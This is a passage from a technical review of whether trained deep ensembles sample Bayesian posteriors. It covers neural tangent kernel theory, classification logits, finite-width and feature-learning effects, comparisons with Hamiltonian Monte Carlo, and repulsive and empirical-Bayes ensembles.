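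This seems to conflict with the earlier result that training all the layers makes the corrections follow Θ. Avidan and colleagues resolve the conflict by tracking how the network changes during training. When T is small, the loss gradient at first dominates both the noise and the weight decay, and the network fits the data much as NTK theory predicts. Once the training error is of order T, the noise has an influence comparable to the gradient's. The weights then wander slowly among solutions that fit the data almost equally well, and gradually lose their dependence on the initial weights.

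Avidan and colleagues describe the transition with a kernel that gives the effect a correction made at time t′ still has on the output at time t. When t and t′ are equal, the kernel is the NTK. It shrinks as the times move apart, because noise and decay gradually erase the correction's effect. Adding up the effects of all past corrections, with a factor of T/s², gives K in the long run.

For example, a network with one hidden layer, identity activations and s = 1 has an NTK of 2K. In the long run, the effect of a correction made a time τ ago is 2K e^(−2Tτ). Integrating this over all past times gives K/T, and multiplying by T gives K. Both layers contribute to each new correction, which doubles its size, but the correction also fades twice as fast as either layer's weights.

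The drawback is that this approach is slow, because the correlation with the initial weights decays like e^(−Tt/s²). With s² = 1 and T = 0.01, it takes 460 units of time to fall to 1%, whereas the time needed for the initial fit does not grow as T shrinks. Making the labels less noisy lengthens the wait in proportion, so this approach cannot reach the noiseless posterior in finite time. *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which also used noisy training to reach the NNGP posterior, pointed out that the method's practical use depends on how quickly the weights explore their distribution. Avidan and colleagues find that test error can rise or fall during the slow phase, depending on the nonlinearity and on the initial and prior variances.

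The order of the limits could also matter. Letting time go to infinity at fixed width gives the exact posterior of a finite network, but the time needed might grow with the width. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) described the relation between this order and the reverse as an open problem for networks that can learn features. Avidan and colleagues take the width to infinity first and still arrive at the NNGP posterior, so the two orders agree in the kernel regime. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) likewise recovers NTK training from the equations for noisy training. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) uses a different scaling that lets features change, and obtains data-dependent kernels in place of K and Θ.

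In the infinite-width limit, training only the last layer reaches the same posterior as Langevin training with far less computation. Langevin training is more attractive at finite width, where it samples the posterior over all the weights and can favour hidden features that explain the labels.

### Which prior should one choose?

The methods that sample a posterior do not all sample the same one:

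| Method | Prior | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer training | K | Hidden layers stay random |
| Penalty towards initial weights, noisy labels | None: K and Θ still differ | Extra copy of the weights during training |
| Adding δ(x) | Θ | Jacobian-vector product and three sets of weights per member |
| Shifted network | Θ, with any mean; gives the posterior mean only | Second copy of the weights |
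| Modified random network distillation | Θ | One distillation model and an estimate of the mean |
| Sampling around a trained network | γ²Θ̂, centred on the trained network | One linear fit per sample |
| Langevin training | K, with weight variance s² | Training time proportional to s²/T |

Θ appears often in this list because methods that change only the starting function, and leave gradient descent as it is, generally end up with Θ as the prior covariance. Adding a random function to the output can change the starting covariance but not A(x), the weights that gradient descent uses to correct errors, and the posterior for any other prior generally requires different weights. The NTK posterior is therefore convenient to sample, but that is no reason to believe its prior.

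A small extension of He and colleagues' method can sample a range of posteriors. Suppose we train the earlier layers at ε times the last layer's learning rate and multiply δ by √ε. The starting function then has covariance K + ε(Θ − K), which is also the kernel that governs training, so with noiseless labels the members are exact posterior samples. Last-layer training is the case ε = 0, and the original method is ε = 1. In the 60° example, raising ε from 0 to 1 moves the result continuously from the NNGP posterior to the NTK posterior. Every value of ε gives a valid Bayesian answer, and Bayes' rule gives no basis for choosing among them.

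The experiments give some reason to prefer Θ when test data are likely to differ from the training data, though a better-chosen scale might work about as well. Close to the training data, Θ's roughness is probably a disadvantage for smooth functions. He and colleagues leave open how to set the depth, architecture and nonlinearity so that the NTK reflects what someone believes about a problem, and Osband and colleagues ended with a similar question about their random prior functions. K is at least the network's own prior, though people seldom choose it to express a belief either. Anyone without a strong belief about the function could treat ε and the overall scale as ordinary kernel settings and choose them by how well the resulting posterior predicts held-out labels.

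## Does the result hold for classification, finite width and feature learning?

The proof that a trained ensemble does not sample a Bayesian posterior assumes squared error, infinite width and a kernel that stays constant during training. Most deep ensembles in use are finite-width classifiers whose hidden layers learn features. In the cases that can be analyzed theoretically, dropping these assumptions changes the ensemble's distribution but does not make it a posterior.

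### Logits that never settle

A classifier usually outputs a number called a logit for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes a single logit f is enough, and the probability of class 1 is

s(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f))

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. With one-hot labels, which put all the probability on one class, raising the correct class's logit always lowers the loss, but no finite logit brings it to zero.

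Take one training point x₁ from class 1 and a constant kernel with Θ(x₁, x₁) = 1. The logit there follows

df/dt = 1 − s(f), which gives f + e^f = f₀ + e^(f₀) + t

and so grows roughly like log t for ever. At t = 100, a member that started at 1 has reached 4.60 and one that started at −1 has reached 4.55. The members are converging on each other, but there is no final function whose distribution one could compare with a posterior. At a new input x with A(x) = 0.7, the logit rises by 0.7 times as much, so it also grows without limit. In the running example, the standard deviation between members at x levels off at 0.61 while their mean keeps rising, and eventually every member is almost certain that x belongs to class 1.

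The growing logits also break the argument for a constant kernel, which relies on the weights staying close to their initial values. In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved that, for fully connected ReLU networks and a simple kind of residual network, the network's kernel differs from Θ by at least λ_min/(2m²) at some pair of inputs and some time during training. Here m is the number of training points and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Θ(X, X), so the bound doesn't shrink as the network widens. They argue by contradiction that if the kernel stayed close to Θ, the logits would diverge, which would force the weights and then the kernel to diverge too. In their experiments the kernel appeared to grow without limit, but they did not prove that it does.

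The order of the limits matters, because the linearisation still works if the training time is fixed while the width grows. Yu and colleagues note that wide networks stay close to the kernel regime early in training. An ensemble of classifiers therefore has a definite infinite-width distribution at any fixed stopping time, but that distribution depends on the stopping time.

### Two ways to keep the kernel constant

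Plenk and colleagues showed that either of two common changes to training restores the kernel regime. One is to add the penalty ½β|θ − θ₀|² on the distance from the initial weights, which acts like observation noise when the loss is squared error. The other is label smoothing, which replaces one-hot targets with ones that give every class some probability, such as 0.95 and 0.05. With either change, the gap between the network and its linearisation is, with high probability, at most of order (log n)^c/√n at all inputs and times, where n is the width and c depends on the architecture. Their proof treats the softmax as part of the loss. If one instead treats the softmax as the network's last layer, the kernel of the resulting probabilities changes during training even in a wide network.

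Label smoothing works because it makes the best logit finite. With a target of 0.95 the loss is lowest at log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and every member ends there at the training point. The trained function is then given by the squared-error formula with the target logits in place of Y, so the ensemble has the same covariance as before. (With more than two classes, adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the result applies to differences between logits.)

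This distribution fails as a posterior for a classifier for a simpler reason than it did for regression. The softmax gives both classes a positive probability at any finite logit, so observing a class can't rule out any logit that the prior allowed. The posterior could put all its weight on 2.94 only if the prior already did, and then observing the opposite label could not move that weight to −2.94.

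The guarantee may also hold only for very wide networks. Plenk and colleagues repeated an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a four-layer network learns whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The kernel diverged when they used one-hot labels. Label smoothing made it converge, but only after it had changed noticeably. A penalty with β = 0.01 kept it almost constant, even at a fairly small width.

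### The trained classifier as a fixed point

With the penalty, training stops where the pull of the labels balances the pull towards the initial weights. For two classes, with labels Y of 0 or 1, the final logits z at the training points satisfy

Θ(X, X)(s(z) − Y) + βz = βf₀(X)

Plenk and colleagues write the left-hand side as a function Φ(z). It is invertible, so z = Φ⁻¹(βf₀(X)), and the logit at any other input is

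f∞(x) = f₀(x) + A(x)(z − f₀(X))

Φ⁻¹ has no closed form, but a computer can solve the equation numerically. One can therefore sample the infinite-width ensemble without training any networks, by drawing initial functions from the GP with kernel K and solving the equation once for each draw. In their experiments, the samples closely matched ensembles of networks trained in the ordinary way.

In the one-point example with β = 1, the equation becomes z = f₀ + 1 − s(z). Members with initial logits of −1, 0 and 1 end at −0.40, 0.40 and 1.23. A member that starts with a higher logit for the correct class moves less, so Φ⁻¹ is nonlinear and the distribution of the trained logits is not Gaussian.

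### Why a collection of most-probable functions is not a posterior

The same final logits minimise

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | zᵢ) + ½β (z − f₀(X))ᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (z − f₀(X))

The first term is the negative log-likelihood, and the second comes from a GP prior with mean f₀ and a kernel proportional to Θ. Plenk and colleagues therefore interpret each member as a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the function with the highest posterior density, under a prior centred on that member's initial function. They divide the logits in the likelihood by a temperature of √β to get the scale right.

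They also point out that the resulting spread differs from Bayesian uncertainty. A Bayesian uses one prior, and the posterior is spread out because many functions remain plausible. A MAP estimate keeps only the posterior's peak, and the ensemble's spread comes from moving the prior mean at random. For linear models with Gaussian noise, also perturbing the labels can make the two spreads equal, because the posterior covariance is the same wherever the posterior is centred, which is not true with cross-entropy.

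The one-point example shows that no prior can make the ensemble a posterior. Let q₁(z) be the density of the trained logit when the label is class 1, and q₀(z) the density when it is class 0. If both were posteriors from the same prior, q₁(z)/q₀(z) would be proportional to the ratio of the likelihoods, s(z)/(1 − s(z)) = e^z, so log q₁(z) − log q₀(z) would equal z plus a constant.

Suppose K = Θ = 1 at the training point and β = 1. A member that ends at z must have started at z − 1 + s(z) if the label was class 1, and at z + s(z) if it was class 0. The initial values are standard Gaussian, and the change of variables contributes the same factor to both densities. Therefore

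log q₁(z) − log q₀(z) = ½[z + s(z)]² − ½[z − 1 + s(z)]² = z + s(z) − ½

The extra s(z) is not constant, so these densities can't both be posteriors from any one prior, Gaussian or not. Making K equal to Θ was enough to turn the ensemble into a posterior with squared error and noiseless labels, but it isn't enough here. A standard Gaussian prior gives a posterior with mean 0.41 and variance 0.83, while the ensemble has the same mean but a variance of 0.68.

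### Comparison with the Laplace approximation

Exact posteriors for GP classifiers have no closed form, and a common substitute is the Laplace approximation. It is a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate, with a covariance that matches the curvature of the log posterior there. Plenk and colleagues make a similar approximation to the ensemble by linearising the gradient of the loss around the MAP estimate for f₀ = 0. The two Gaussians then have the same mean. If K = Θ, the Laplace covariance exceeds the ensemble's by

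β Θ(x, X) G⁻ᵀ H G⁻¹ Θ(X, x′), with G = Θ(X, X)H + βI

where H holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the training logits. This difference is a valid covariance, so the ensemble is never more uncertain than the Laplace approximation. In real networks K is smaller than Θ, which lowers the ensemble's variance further. For β other than 1, the comparison applies to a posterior whose likelihood is raised to the power 1/β.

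In the one-point example, the Laplace variance is 0.81 and the approximate ensemble variance is 0.65, each slightly below its exact value. With squared error, H is the identity matrix, and the difference between the Laplace and ensemble variances equals the variance that perturbing each member's labels would add. So part of the shortfall in classification occurs, as in regression, because the members all train on identical labels.

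### How quickly finite networks approach the limit

For squared error, Mosig García and colleagues tested their log n/n bound on the squared Wasserstein distance from the Gaussian limit. They trained 10,000 networks on a single point at each of several widths from 2 to 256, and the distance fell roughly as a power of the width. The bound may be loose, since the squared distance for untrained networks shrinks like 1/n². They leave open the case of more than one hidden layer. *Quantitative convergence of trained quantum neural networks to a Gaussian process* (2024) gives a bound that holds at all training times, unlike theirs, but it applies to networks built from quantum circuits.

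Convergence alone implies that sufficiently wide finite networks trained by gradient descent do not sample their Bayesian posterior. As the width grows, the distribution of trained networks approaches the infinite-width ensemble distribution, while the posterior of the finite Bayesian network approaches the NNGP posterior. Since these limits differ, the finite-width distributions must also differ beyond some width. The argument doesn't determine that width, and it doesn't apply to narrow networks.

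### A kernel that varies between members

At finite width, each ensemble member has its own random kernel Θ̂ and therefore its own correction weights Â(x). The term Â(x)Y, which is the same for all members in the infinite-width limit, differs between them and adds variance.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field Neural Networks*, isolate this effect by subtracting each network's initial function, which in the infinite-width kernel regime would leave no disagreement at all. At width n, with one training point and label y, the variance of the training error between members is approximately

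κy²t²e^(−2λt)/n

where λ is the limiting kernel's value at that point and κ/n is the variance of the finite kernel there. Members with larger kernels learn faster, so the variance rises until t = 1/λ and then vanishes as they all fit the label. At other inputs some disagreement remains after training.

For the ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs 60° apart, the variance of Â(x) in the linearised network is about 0.44/n. A label y therefore adds about 0.44y²/n to the ensemble's variance, whose infinite-width limit is 0.648. With 100 hidden units, a label of 1 adds about 0.004 and a label of 10 adds about 0.44. The finite ensemble's variance thus depends on the labels, unlike the limiting variance. This doesn't by itself make the ensemble more or less Bayesian, because labels also affect the posterior variance of a finite Bayesian network.

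Larger datasets strengthen these effects. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that in a two-layer linear network, the variance of the training error grows like the number of training points divided by the width. Their approximation became inaccurate once the number of training points was comparable to the width. In practice, the number of training points is often far larger than the width.

Finite width also changes the average prediction, so averaging many finite networks does not recover the infinite-width prediction. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight convolutional networks at each width on CIFAR-10 and found that the averaged predictions of narrow networks improved more slowly than those of wide ones. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) found that an ensemble of narrow networks did worse than a single wide one.

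### When features can change, members agree

The kernel regime results from how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width. For one hidden layer, the output is a sum over n units multiplied by 1/√n. The mean-field scaling multiplies the sum by 1/n instead and raises the learning rate to compensate. Each unit then has to change by an amount that does not vanish with width, so the network learns features. But the initial output then has variance K/n, so at a width of 10,000 its standard deviation is a hundredth of its value under the 1/√n scaling.

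Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this idea to deep networks with the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which scales each layer so that training changes the layer as much as possible without making the outputs diverge. They proved that, within a broad family of scalings, every stable infinite-width limit in which the network learns either follows kernel gradient descent or learns features, but not both. In every feature-learning limit, the initial output is zero.

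All the spread of a kernel-regime ensemble comes from the initial function f₀, so this scaling removes the source of the spread. The random initial weights do not restore it. In the mean-field case, the output is an average over the units, and as n grows it depends only on the distribution of the units' weights, which is the same for every member. Members that see the same examples in the same order therefore compute the same function. Members that see them in different orders can still compute different functions, because each step in Yang and Hu's limit changes the function by a finite amount.

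At finite width some randomness remains. *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Descours, Guillin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer that learn from a stream of new examples. At width n, the prediction is a deterministic function plus a Gaussian fluctuation of order 1/√n. The paper derives the covariance of this fluctuation as a less compute-intensive substitute for training an ensemble. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) gives a single bound on the distance from the deterministic limit that holds at all training times, provided the limiting network's loss falls quickly enough. If that loss falls like t^(−a), the squared distance shrinks at least as fast as n^(−min(1, a/6)).

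Feature learning can reduce the remaining variance. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 networks with 256 hidden units on one example and found that networks with stronger feature learning disagreed less at a test input. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks in the Lazy and Rich Regimes*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) measured the dataset size at which variance between initialisations accounts for over half of the test error, and found that this size was larger for networks with more feature learning.

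Vyas and colleagues tested the prediction on larger μP networks. On five million small images, networks with as few as 128 channels per layer had almost the same loss curves as wider ones, and wide networks also agreed on individual test images. Comparable agreement required a width of about 512 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and about 4,000 for transformers trained on Wikipedia text. The variance between initialisations was inversely proportional to width. On the harder tasks, networks of different widths differed more later in training, and variance was much larger when networks trained repeatedly on data with half the labels corrupted.

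In the kernel regime, the ensemble members disagree away from the data, but the amount of disagreement is somewhat different from a posterior's. In the feature-learning limit, they agree even where there are no data. If the untrained ensemble were the prior, it would put all its probability on the zero function, so no data could change it. A prior that allows other functions would leave some uncertainty after a finite number of noisy labels.

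At finite width, doubling the number of units roughly halves the variance of predictions across the ensemble, even when the data stay the same. The size of this variance therefore can't represent a belief about the unknown function, although its pattern across inputs might still show where predictions are less reliable.

### Which regime do practical networks resemble?

Networks trained from scratch mostly resemble the feature-learning regime. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a review by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), notes that linearised networks do not capture the feature learning of ordinary networks and often overestimate how much data a task requires. The regime depends on output scale as well as width. In an experiment the review reproduces, a network with 200 hidden units barely moved its weights when its output was multiplied by 30, but reorganised them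 around the features of the task when the multiplier was 0.1.

Practical networks are not at the feature-learning limit either. Vyas and colleagues found deviations from it on hard tasks and repeated data, which suggests that members of real ensembles will often disagree, even though the limit predicts perfect agreement. Neither that prediction nor the kernel-regime covariance is a reliable estimate of the spread of an ensemble of ordinary-sized networks.

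Fine-tuning may be an exception. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to their linearisation when they are fine-tuned. The kernel theory could then apply, with the pretrained weights as the starting point. If all ensemble members start from the same pretrained weights, they share one initial function and one kernel, so under the linearised theory, members fitting the same targets should end at the same function. Any disagreement would have to come from another source, such as a newly initialised output layer or separate pretraining runs.

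## Do ensembles approximate a posterior in some other sense?

An ensemble that does not sample a posterior exactly might still give nearly the same predictions as a posterior would, or it might sample an unusual posterior. Researchers have defended deep ensembles as Bayesian on both grounds. Most of their evidence comes from networks of ordinary size, where the infinite-width formulas are at best approximate.

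### Covering several solutions

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, start from the integral that defines the posterior predictive distribution. Averaging over random posterior draws is one way to estimate this integral, but it may not be the best with only a handful of networks. Two weight settings that compute nearly the same function are redundant in the average, even if both are highly probable. Wilson and Izmailov therefore want networks that fit the data well and differ in their predictions.

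One view is that the loss landscape has many basins, each of which leads gradient descent to its own solution. Predictions vary little within a basin and much more between basins. Variational inference, a common way to approximate the posterior with little compute, replaces it with a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian that covers a single basin, so drawing more networks from it adds little variety to the predictions. Ensemble members start from different weights and tend to end in different basins, so each one adds more variety.

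To test this, they ran 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a one-dimensional regression problem with gaps in the data. This sampling method is slow but converges to the exact posterior, so it served as the reference. In the gaps, an ensemble of 50 networks was about as uncertain as the reference, while variational inference was extremely overconfident. Adding networks to the ensemble quickly reduced its Wasserstein distance from the reference, but drawing more samples from the variational Gaussian made almost no difference.

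The weak point in the argument is that a deep ensemble gives each of its M members the same weight, 1/M. Points that are not random draws from the posterior need unequal weights to make up for that, as in numerical integration. Suppose one basin holds 90% of the posterior probability and another holds 10%, but half of all initialisations lead to each. The ensemble will split its members about evenly between the two, and adding more members makes the split closer to even.

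McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, make the related objection that ensemble members sit at local peaks of the posterior density, so the ensemble does not converge to the posterior as it grows. They trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, and the forecasts stopped improving at about 10 to 20 members. By then the ensemble average was probably close to its limit, which need not be the posterior average.

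Wilson and Izmailov also proposed MultiSWAG, which represents each basin by more than one point. It fits a Gaussian around each independently trained network and draws 20 networks from each Gaussian. It takes no longer to train than a deep ensemble and did considerably better on heavily corrupted photographs, though it needs many more networks at prediction time. Because it draws the same number of networks from each Gaussian, it still gives every basin equal weight.

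In the infinite-width limit, each member's linearised loss is convex, so the picture of separate basins does not apply. Members differ only in directions that the data leave undetermined. The exact formulas partly support the conclusion, though not the argument for it, because the ensemble's variance in the one-hidden-layer example was close to the NNGP posterior's, although the means were further apart.

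### A comparison with long sampling runs

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of comparison on a realistic image classifier, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the log posterior density, then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for simulation errors. Each draw required 70,248 gradient computations on the full training set. They spread the work over 512 specialised processors, and the total was equivalent to more than 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

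Izmailov and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10. They did not randomly distort the training images, and they replaced batch normalisation, which makes the training examples depend on one another. Both techniques make the likelihood hard to define. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240.

Nobody can prove that such chains have converged. In weight space, there were clear signs that the chains were sampling different regions along some directions. Convergence looked better in the predictions. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities, the variance of the pooled chains was less than 10% higher than the average variance within a single chain.

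They measured closeness to HMC in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images for which two methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two methods' class probabilities, averaged over the images, so it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1. The table also gives accuracy on the test images and on corrupted versions of them.

| Method | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
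|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Noisy training with momentum and a cyclical learning rate | 92.7% | 0.099 | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 91.5% | 0.110 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

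A single network is 0.190 from the posterior prediction, and separate HMC chains are 0.074 from each other. The ensemble covers about two thirds of the distance between those figures. It comes closer than variational inference, which people routinely call Bayesian, and nearly as close as stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, a version of Langevin training that uses small batches. (The paper's text gives the ensemble the lower total variation of those last two on ordinary images, but its table of results shows the reverse.)

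So there is decent evidence that a large ensemble roughly approximates the posterior's average prediction on this problem. But both measures use only the averaged class probabilities for one image at a time, so they would not detect the wrong amount of disagreement between members around the right average, or the wrong covariance between predictions for different images. The infinite-width comparison depends on that disagreement and covariance.

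The results on corrupted images complicate the idea that ensembles work well because they approximate a posterior. On those images, agreement between the ensemble and HMC fell to 79.3%, and the ensemble was six percentage points more accurate. On ordinary images, the ensemble was more confident than HMC, and its confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. In both cases the ensemble did better where it departed from the posterior, although HMC was still slightly more accurate on ordinary images.

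### How often training reaches each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) came closer to the original question in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by comparing the probability that training ends at a particular function with that function's posterior probability. They trained networks on 10,000 images to tell even from odd handwritten digits. Because two continuous functions almost never coincide exactly, they counted two networks as the same function if both assigned the same labels to a set of 100 test images.

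There are about 10³⁰ such strings. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times with squared error, stopping each run once it classified every training image correctly. They then drew a million samples from the NNGP posterior and labelled each output by its sign. A few tens of strings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for those strings usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 strings that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks' probability and 99.96% of the posterior's.

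The match is striking because the posterior probabilities of strings consistent with the training data can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues explain it by the sizes of the regions that functions occupy in weight space. If one function occupies a vastly larger region than another, gradient descent from a random start will probably reach it more often, though not necessarily in proportion to the region's size. They take this as evidence that the preference for simple functions that generalise well comes mostly from the architecture, not the optimiser.

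This is all consistent with the infinite-width theorem, because recording only the sign of each output discards most of what the theorem describes. In the example with one training point labelled 1, the probability of a positive output 60° from that point is 0.72 for the ensemble and 0.78 for the NNGP posterior. At 5°, both probabilities are practically 1. Even the NTK posterior, which has nine times the ensemble's variance there, gives a positive output 99.99% of the time, so counting labels close to the data would hardly distinguish the three distributions.

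The digits are mostly easy cases of this kind. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a string is roughly the product of 100 label probabilities. On average, fewer than two labels in each string were wrong. If most of the factors are close to 1 under both distributions, the products for the most common strings will be similar.

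The measurements also show that the distributions differ. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior, a gap too large to be chance with a million samples of each. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the error rose to 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. The strings that both methods found then made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. The close match therefore seems to depend on a task for which a few functions dominate.

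Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the NTK's predictions for trained networks, and the strings that appeared covered only 65.8% of the real networks' probability. By this measure, the NNGP posterior described the trained networks better than the infinite-width theory of their training did. The researchers suspect that the theory's infinitesimal learning rate is responsible. The theorem still holds, but its formula may describe networks like these poorly.

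*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) makes a different claim, about a single training run. With a constant learning rate, stochastic gradient descent keeps moving around one optimum without converging. With properly tuned settings, the points it visits approximate the posterior near that optimum. The randomness comes from the batches within that run, whereas an ensemble keeps only the end point of each run.

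### What an ensemble's training leaves out

The comparisons so far measure how close ensembles come to a posterior. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, show which parts of Bayesian inference the training procedure lacks. They treat learning as a search over probability distributions q on the weights instead of over single settings. Let ℓ(θ) be the negative log-likelihood of the training data and p(θ) the prior. The Bayesian posterior is the q that minimises

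∫ ℓ(θ) q(θ) dθ − ∫ log p(θ) q(θ) dθ + ∫ q(θ) log q(θ) dθ

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second rewards staying where the prior is high. The third, the negative entropy of q, penalises concentrated distributions. The second and third terms sum to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

If we drop the last two terms and follow the steepest descent of the first, each particle (one setting of the weights) moves down the gradient of ℓ independently of the others, as in deep ensemble training. Wild and colleagues prove that if the loss has separate minima, the share of particles that ends at each one equals the probability that a random initialisation falls in its basin. This share does not depend on the basin's posterior probability, and it is the even split in the earlier example.

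This theorem does not cover continuous sets of minima, which real networks usually have. But Wild and colleagues note that the dependence on the initial distribution remains in that case, as it does in the infinite-width limit.

Weight decay restores the second term, making each member a MAP estimate, but it does not restore the third, the entropy term. In the earlier single-weight example with one observation y, every member ends at 0.8y, so the variance across members is zero instead of the posterior's 0.2. Adding noise to each step, as Langevin training does, restores the entropy term and gives the right variance.

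Repulsion between members can supply the same term without noise. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, update each member θᵢ by a small step in the direction

∇ log p(θᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(θᵢ, θⱼ) / Σⱼ k(θᵢ, θⱼ)

Here k is a function that is large when two members are close together, and the gradients are with respect to θᵢ. The first part pulls the member towards weights with high posterior density. The second estimates the gradient of the ensemble's log density, and subtracting it pushes members away from crowded regions.

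In the single-weight example, the posterior pulls each member towards 0.8y with a force of 5d, where d is the member's distance from 0.8y. If the ensemble has a Gaussian distribution with variance v, ideal repulsion pushes the member outwards with a force of d/v. The two forces balance when v = 0.2, which is the posterior variance. The balance is exact only if the estimate of the ensemble's density is exact, which requires infinitely many members. A single member has no others to repel it, so it ends at the MAP estimate.

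In large networks, members can also move apart in weight space without making more diverse predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried repulsion in function space, which compares the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports that others have applied repulsion to hidden features or to the gradients with respect to the inputs.

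On a one-dimensional regression problem, ensembles with repulsion in function space came close to the HMC posterior. Ordinary ensembles, and those with repulsion in weight space, gave too little uncertainty between two clusters of data. Wilson and Izmailov had found ordinary ensembles adequate in this kind of gap. The experiments differed in their details, and the conflict suggests that one should not generalise from either result.

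On images the benefits were mixed. For pictures of clothing, function-space repulsion raised accuracy slightly, from 91.1% to between 91.2% and 91.3%. It also made unfamiliar images easier to detect, raising the chance that one received a more uncertain prediction than a familiar image from 0.958 to about 0.97. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy from 85.6% to about 84.8% and that chance from 0.843 to about 0.79, though detection improved a little when D'Angelo and Fortuin used the disagreement between members to identify unfamiliar images. Weight-space repulsion raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

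Wild and colleagues also tested adding noise and repulsion on eight regression datasets. The ordinary ensemble gave the test labels the highest likelihood on three datasets, the ensemble with noise on another three, and the ensemble with noise and repulsion on the remaining two. Their repulsion comes from an extra penalty in the objective, so the ensemble with both converges to a well-defined distribution that is not the ordinary posterior.

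They attribute the lack of a consistent gain to the small number of members. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 particles, 16 of the particles each ended up alone in a minimum. Noise only moved them around within it, and there were no nearby particles to repel them. If the loss of a real network is similar, the missing terms matter in theory but have little effect on an ensemble of five or ten members, and corrected ensembles of the sizes people use are probably still far from the posterior.

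### A prior learned from the data

These arguments all compare ensembles with a posterior whose prior was chosen in advance. In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) instead consider empirical Bayes, which learns the prior from the data, often by choosing the one with the highest marginal likelihood. They allow any distribution over the weights as the prior and show that ensembles already find one that maximizes the marginal likelihood.

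The marginal likelihood is the average of p(D | θ) over the prior, so it cannot exceed the largest value of p(D | θ). It reaches that value only if the prior puts all its probability on weights that maximise the likelihood. If all M ensemble members maximise the likelihood, a prior that gives each member probability 1/M therefore maximises the marginal likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these probabilities by the same likelihood and rescales, so the posterior equals the prior. Averaging the members' predictions is then exact Bayesian averaging.

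The mathematics is correct, and infinitely wide networks meet the condition when they fit noiseless labels exactly. Classifiers generally do not, because no finite logits maximise the likelihood of one-hot labels. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a bounded set of weights, but every member must still reach exactly the same likelihood. With 50,000 training examples, a difference of 0.0001 in average loss between two members makes the likelihood of one e⁵, or about 148, times that of the other. Bayes' rule would then give the better member 99.3% of the weight instead of half.

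A larger problem is that the construction requires very little. A single trained network is also an optimal prior and its own posterior, and so are five identical copies of it. In the 60° example, any distribution over functions that pass through the training point qualifies, whether its variance at the new input is 0, 0.648 or 100. The account therefore cannot explain why an ensemble should beat one network or why its members should disagree by any particular amount. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such priors could be said to "trivialize Bayesian inference", and that their result does not identify the prior with the best uncertainty estimates.

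The reverse-engineered prior P_X was less extreme because it depended on the training inputs but not on their labels, so conditioning on the labels still added information. With a prior made of M trained networks, new data can only change the relative weights of those M networks. In the running example, two members predict 1.3 and 1.6 at the new input. If a noiseless label of 2 is then observed there, neither fits it, and Bayes' rule gives no posterior. Retraining finds new weights that fit both labels, but the old prior gave those weights probability zero.

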